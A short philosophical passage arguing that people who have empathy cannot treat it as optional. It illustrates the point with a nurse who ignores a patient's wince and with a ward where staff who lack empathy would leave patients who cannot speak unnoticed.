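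The existence of a substitute for empathy also doesn't show that people who have empathy are free to ignore it. *The indispensability of empathy*, a dissertation, argues that empathy puts people in a better position to make and correct moral judgements, and that they can't treat it as optional. This is plausible for a nurse who sees a patient wince but does nothing because the next pain assessment isn't due yet. She can't excuse herself by saying that a colleague without empathy would have had to wait for the assessment. Her obligation comes from what she can notice, so it doesn't show that her colleague needs empathy too.

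A substitute for empathy that depends on other people can also disappear. A doctor who never senses anyone's distress may do well on a ward where the nurses sense it. If the hospital replaced those nurses with people like him, the staff would still have the protocol and the pain charts, and patients who can speak could still complain. But a patient who can't speak would lose the people most likely to notice that something was wrong.
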